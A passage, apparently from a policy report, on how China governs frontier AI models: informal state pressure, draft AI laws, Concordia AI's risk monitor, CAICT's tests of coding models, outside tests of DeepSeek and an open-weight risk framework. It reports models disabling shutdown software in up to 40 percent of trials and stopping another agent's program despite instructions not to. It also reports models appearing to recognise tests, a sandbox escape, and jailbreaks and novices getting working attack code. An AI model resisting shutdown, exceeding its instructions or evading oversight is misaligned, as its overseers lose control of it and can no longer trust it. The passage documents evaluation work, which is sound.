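#### Pressure behind closed doors

Before the delay, Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a July 2026 Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the talks covered possible licensing, perhaps for open-weight models too. Officials also considered restricting the funding of AI start-ups and treating leaks of proprietary model technology as an offence under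 the National Security Law.

Z.ai took part in these talks about a month before it held back GLM-5.3, but the timing alone does not show that officials requested the delay. Z.ai gave a technical reason that fits its test results, and it also had a commercial reason to say publicly that its model was too good at hacking to release at once.

Informal pressure can still be very effective in China. Developers depend on the state for their filings, and many also need state customers and investors. A phone call from a ministry could delay a release without any order that the company could challenge or the public could read. In an emergency, this might be enough, and it might be faster than a formal procedure.

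It is a poor basis for managing catastrophic risk in normal times because the company may not know whether officials object to the model's danger or to its value to foreign competitors. The company would have to add safeguards and retest the model to address the danger, but it could keep the technology in China by withholding the weights from foreigners while still using the model freely at home.

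RANE notes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from using two Anthropic models. China's draft rules would not allow quite the same step, because they don't cover access through apps and programming interfaces.

### The proposed AI law

A national AI law could give the state clear power over frontier models, including those that developers keep internal. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have published proposals for one, but these have no legal force.

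The group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences goes furthest on extreme risk. In an article on the planned version 4.0 of its model law, it calls for managing the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models throughout their life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that developers would have to assess risks and take technical measures to prevent catastrophes that loss of control or failures spreading between systems might cause. The group would also extend these duties to AI agents.

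A duty that covers a model's whole life would begin before launch, unlike the duties in the 2023 Measures. However, the article only outlined ten changes, and a duty to "assess" can mean anything from a short memo to months of testing. Developers would need to know which models are covered and what the assessment must include.

Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law make a similar argument in a list of ten research topics. They write that as AI becomes more capable, its risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They want the law to provide technical safety standards for frontier systems, as well as warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks, including misuse and loss of control.

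Scholars at Nanjing University published the third proposal, a 13-page "basic law", on 9 April 2026. It is less than half the length of the other two groups' drafts. It would ban uses of AI that harm national security or support terrorism. Its high-risk class includes AI in critical infrastructure, healthcare and the courts, and systems with capabilities that may trigger systemic risk, such as automated decision-making and social mobilisation. A frontier model could fit some of these descriptions, but the draft does not single out such models by computing power or by their ability to help make weapons. The draft's lead author, Chen Kun, has proposed a separate statute on risk regulation, which could include such details.

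Officials have sent mixed signals about whether any of this will become law. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for new laws and systems to monitor risk, and Trivium China (2026) thought stronger controls on the release of open-source models might follow. The Jamestown Foundation likewise expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

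State media had published the opposite view a few months earlier, in two April 2026 articles arguing that "conditions are not ripe" for a unified national law and that a systematic one was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such fast-changing technology.

The objection has some merit. A detailed AI law written in early 2023 would have focused on chatbots, and agents would have made parts of it obsolete within three years. Any fixed numerical threshold also becomes outdated. The model with 2 trillion parameters in the example above fell below both the Californian and the European computing thresholds.

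But this argument is mainly about where to put the details. A short statute could require developers of the most capable models to test them during training, report serious results and stop when ordered to. It could leave the thresholds to a ministry that can revise them every year. The Nanjing draft already uses this structure but does not include those duties.

Ministries could begin without waiting for the statute. The export draft shows that they can agree on a definition of an advanced model, and the ethics measures already apply before a project starts. If MIIT and its partners added models above the export thresholds to the list for expert review, outside experts would examine China's largest training projects before they began, including projects for models that the developer never meant to release.

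## What tests and company practice show about Chinese models

No Chinese rule requires developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risk, so the evidence comes from voluntary tests and voluntary company disclosures. Tests of several Chinese models suggest that safeguards against misuse are improving, but that determined attackers can still get past them. DeepSeek's models also often disable shutdown mechanisms in tests.

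The state leaves most of this testing to others. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, is a network of existing institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

### How Concordia AI's monitor works

The broadest set of results comes from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which Concordia AI launched in November 2025. It monitors models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

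Concordia runs two kinds of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One kind measures capability, such as whether a model can exploit a software flaw or work out why a laboratory procedure failed. The other measures safety, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, withstands jailbreaks (tricks for getting around its refusals) and answers honestly.

Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and its Risk Index in each of the four areas reflects both. A capable model with weak safeguards has a high index, but good safeguards can keep even a very capable model's index low. This is why OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in the first report.

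Concordia also identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, if model A scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, a model that scores 70 and 60 is excluded because A is more capable and less safe. A model that scores 60 and 20 would be included because it is less safe than A. Most of the models in this group were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. They scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

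For an open-weight model, whose refusals an attacker can remove, the Capability Score is a better guide to the danger than the index.

### What the monitor found

The first report covered the third quarter of 2025:

| Risk | Rise in the highest Risk Index over a year | Examples of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The top score for exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7, and on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, from 25 to 40 |
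| Biological | 38% | Four models were better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols |
| Chemical | 17% | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose slightly, and 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
| Loss of control | 50% | On a test of honesty, four models scored above 80 and 30% of models scored below 50 |

The percentages in the second column are the highest index any model had reached so far. This figure can never fall, and one risky release can raise it even if most other models become safer.

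The cyber, biological and chemical risk indices rose sharply and then declined for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models, while Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. In a test with 31 jailbreak methods, 40 percent of all models scored above 80. Only the GPT and Claude families, neither of them Chinese, stayed above 80 throughout.

Honesty is an indirect measure of loss of control. A model that misrepresents its abilities or intentions is harder to supervise, but one that answers every question truthfully could still delete files it was supposed to leave alone.

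Refusal rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40 percent of the models refused more than 80 percent of the questions. On another set, only 15 percent of the models did. A regulator who wanted to require an 80 percent refusal rate would first have to decide which questions to use.

#### May 2026: misuse and loss of control diverge

Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the group's *AI Safety in China*.

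One likely explanation is that misuse is easier to work on. A developer can collect harmful requests, train the model to refuse them and count the refusals. It is much harder to list every way an AI agent might deceive its operator, and training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents does not teach it to accept being switched off.

Chinese rules encourage the same imbalance, because the filing test sets a quota for refusals but doesn't cover loss of control. However, the monitor also covers foreign developers that never file in China, so Chinese rules cannot explain the whole trend.

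#### August 2026: several models cross a threshold

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In an update on 12 August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

This looks much larger than the increases of 17 to 50 percent in the first report, but the figures may not be comparable, since a new version can bring new tests or a new scale. A tripled index means that models did much better on dangerous tasks, that their safeguards did not keep up, or both. It doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become three times as likely.

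The threshold is Concordia's own and has no legal effect. A Chinese developer whose model crosses it does not have to tell the government, add a safeguard or delay a release.

### Coding models that write attack code

The state research institute CAICT has found similar weaknesses in Chinese models. In November 2025, it published a safety evaluation of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the results.

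CAICT tested whether the models would write malicious code from a description, rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, and explain code correctly. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

Writing code from a description was the most worrying task. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code maliciously.

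This is much closer to a dangerous-capability test than anything in the filing procedure, because it measures what a novice can get out of a model. A comparison group of novices who had only the attack tools already available online would make it more informative.

CAICT showed less interest in other catastrophic risks. In a report published at the same time, it proposed prioritizing harms by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term. That estimate of likelihood has looked too low since the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

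The Chinese model that got around a British sandbox in August 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the UK AI Security Institute was testing.

Models that score high on cyber benchmarks can't always carry out real attacks. Chinese researchers built a harder test, PACEbench, with several connected computers, uncertain targets and working defences. They tested seven frontier models in 2025. The models could exploit some single flaws but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a significant threat. That conclusion is now out of date, but the test is still useful because it shows whether a model can link the steps of an attack.

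### Two outside tests of DeepSeek

Two Chinese organisations tested DeepSeek models in detail in autumn 2026. DeepSeek paid for one test and was not involved in the other.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which compares V4 Pro with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own predecessor. V4 Pro was less dangerous than the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and could help with laboratory troubleshooting.

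However, the model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. External guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but downloaded copies of the model don't include them.

Fangcun AI, a group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a smaller and newer model, V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of trials after a warning that shutdown was imminent, close to the 40 percent that Concordia measured for V4 Pro without guardrails. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent.

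The drop suggests that the model was trying to finish its task and had no fixed aim of staying switched on. A developer could add the instruction to every session on its own service, but someone running a downloaded copy might not know to do this. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

Both organisations noticed that the models often seemed to recognise the tests, so the shutdown figures could be too high or too low. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or it may play along with an obviously artificial scenario.

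#### How independent is Concordia?

Concordia designed and ran the DeepSeek test itself. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. Those are sensible protections, and the report includes results that DeepSeek would probably not have wanted.

But a company can still choose its evaluator and decide whether to hire it again. DeepSeek also benefits from the main finding, because a model weaker than the best open-weight model falls into the most lenient level of the release policy that DeepSeek published a week later.

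Concordia also offers consulting, promotes AI safety policy and runs the monitor whose results support that policy. In the same month as the DeepSeek report, it published a risk framework with Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models in the comparison. These ties are a good reason for a government tester or a second organisation to repeat the most important measurements. They don't show that Concordia's numbers are wrong, and Fangcun's similar shutdown result is some reassurance.

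### What companies promise and publish

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary AI safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about what their models can and cannot do.

Chinese companies followed through poorly on their commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments in 2025. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed separate international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was uneven too.

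METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies 12 companies with a policy for dangerous capabilities. They include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) likewise lists frameworks for five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud.

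Chinese companies have also published few safety test results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

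The percentage counts every release equally, including old models that nobody would now consider dangerous. Even so, nine results published by launch day is very few for nine companies over almost six years. The companies may have run more tests privately, and they submit safety assessments to the CAC that the public never sees. An unpublished test can still lead a company to fix a problem, but outsiders cannot check whether the test was any good or whether the company acted on it.

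The position of four major developers had become quite uneven by December 2026:

| Developer | Policy or practice | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A risk policy with conditions for publishing weights | Concordia AI, Fangcun AI and CAICT |
| Z.AI | Co-wrote a framework for open-weight models and delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 | CAICT's coding evaluation and Concordia AI's comparison |
| Moonshot | Measures to curb cyber offence with Kimi, which Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October | The UK AI Security Institute and Concordia AI's comparison |
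| Alibaba | Signed the 2024 commitments | CAICT's coding evaluation and Concordia AI's monitor |

Z.AI started becoming more transparent before DeepSeek did. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits it with sharing more about how it assesses risk. The index also criticises the industry as a whole for narrow tests, weak validity and external reviews that are far from independent. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded to the institute's survey for the 2026 index. Two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, did not respond either.

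### When a model is too dangerous to release

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for frontier models in July 2025 and a second version a year later. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In each area, a "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that the developer needs stronger safeguards. In their first analysis, the two organisations found no model that had crossed a red line.

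In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted this system to models whose weights anyone can download. Tse works at Concordia, and three of the contributors are from Z.AI. The two versions treat a model's risk level as follows:

| Zone | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Launch with standard measures | Publish the weights |
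| Yellow | Launch with stronger safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release |

A developer decides on the zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope with the harm. Suppose a model can guide a novice through the step where most novices fail in a weapons project. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, monitoring might catch the novice. Once the weights are public, a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model online, where the novice can simply download it. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models.

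They also think that before any open release, the developer needs to retrain its own model for harmful purposes, as an attacker would, and measure what it can then do. This is a much better test than asking the original model dangerous questions, which shows only the minimum an attacker could achieve.

Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro did not meet this standard because the testers used the model through its public interface and did not retrain the weights. The finding that V4 Pro is less dangerous than the best open-weight models therefore applies to the model as DeepSeek supplies it, and a retrained copy could be more dangerous.

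Tse and colleagues favour filtering dangerous material from the training data, which TC260 has recommended since 2024. They cite recent studies in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had patched afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. "Unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, was much less durable. In some cases, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back.

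The framework is weaker on loss of control. It omits this risk from its list of dangers that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. But Concordia's own DeepSeek test is evidence that open release does increase the risk, because V4 Pro resisted shutdown more than three times as often without guardrails, and open release lets people run the model without them.

The thresholds also depend on what the framework calls a holistic judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones, and a company could choose the zone it prefers. The document makes recommendations to developers in general, and even Z.AI has no legal duty to follow it.

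### How much is due to Chinese regulation?

The filing system might explain the better safeguards against misuse. Companies have to show officials that their models refuse prohibited requests, and training for this could easily make a model refuse questions about weapons as well. The decline in DeepSeek's, Qwen's and MiniMax's risk indices during 2025 fits this explanation.

However, the GPT and Claude models had lower indices without going through the Chinese filing. Developers everywhere have commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing answers, and they learn from each other's published methods. CAICT's results also show that the filing does little about risks outside its list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI offer chatbots in China that had to pass the filing, yet their coding models often wrote attack code for novices.

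Foreign law may have had as much influence on the newest company policies. DeepSeek's policy and Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro both use the EU AI Act's term "systemic risk" in their titles. DeepSeek's four risk areas also closely match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, four months before DeepSeek published the policy. Concordia had also taken part in an EU workshop on the requirements for outside evaluators. A company that wants to keep offering its models in Europe has an obvious reason to adopt such a policy and get an outside assessment, though DeepSeek has not given European law as its reason.

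Chinese officials may also have pressed for these steps in private. Their influence would be clearer if Chinese companies made a change together soon after a new Chinese requirement and foreign companies did not. Labels on AI-generated content fit this pattern, but no dangerous-capability test does so far.
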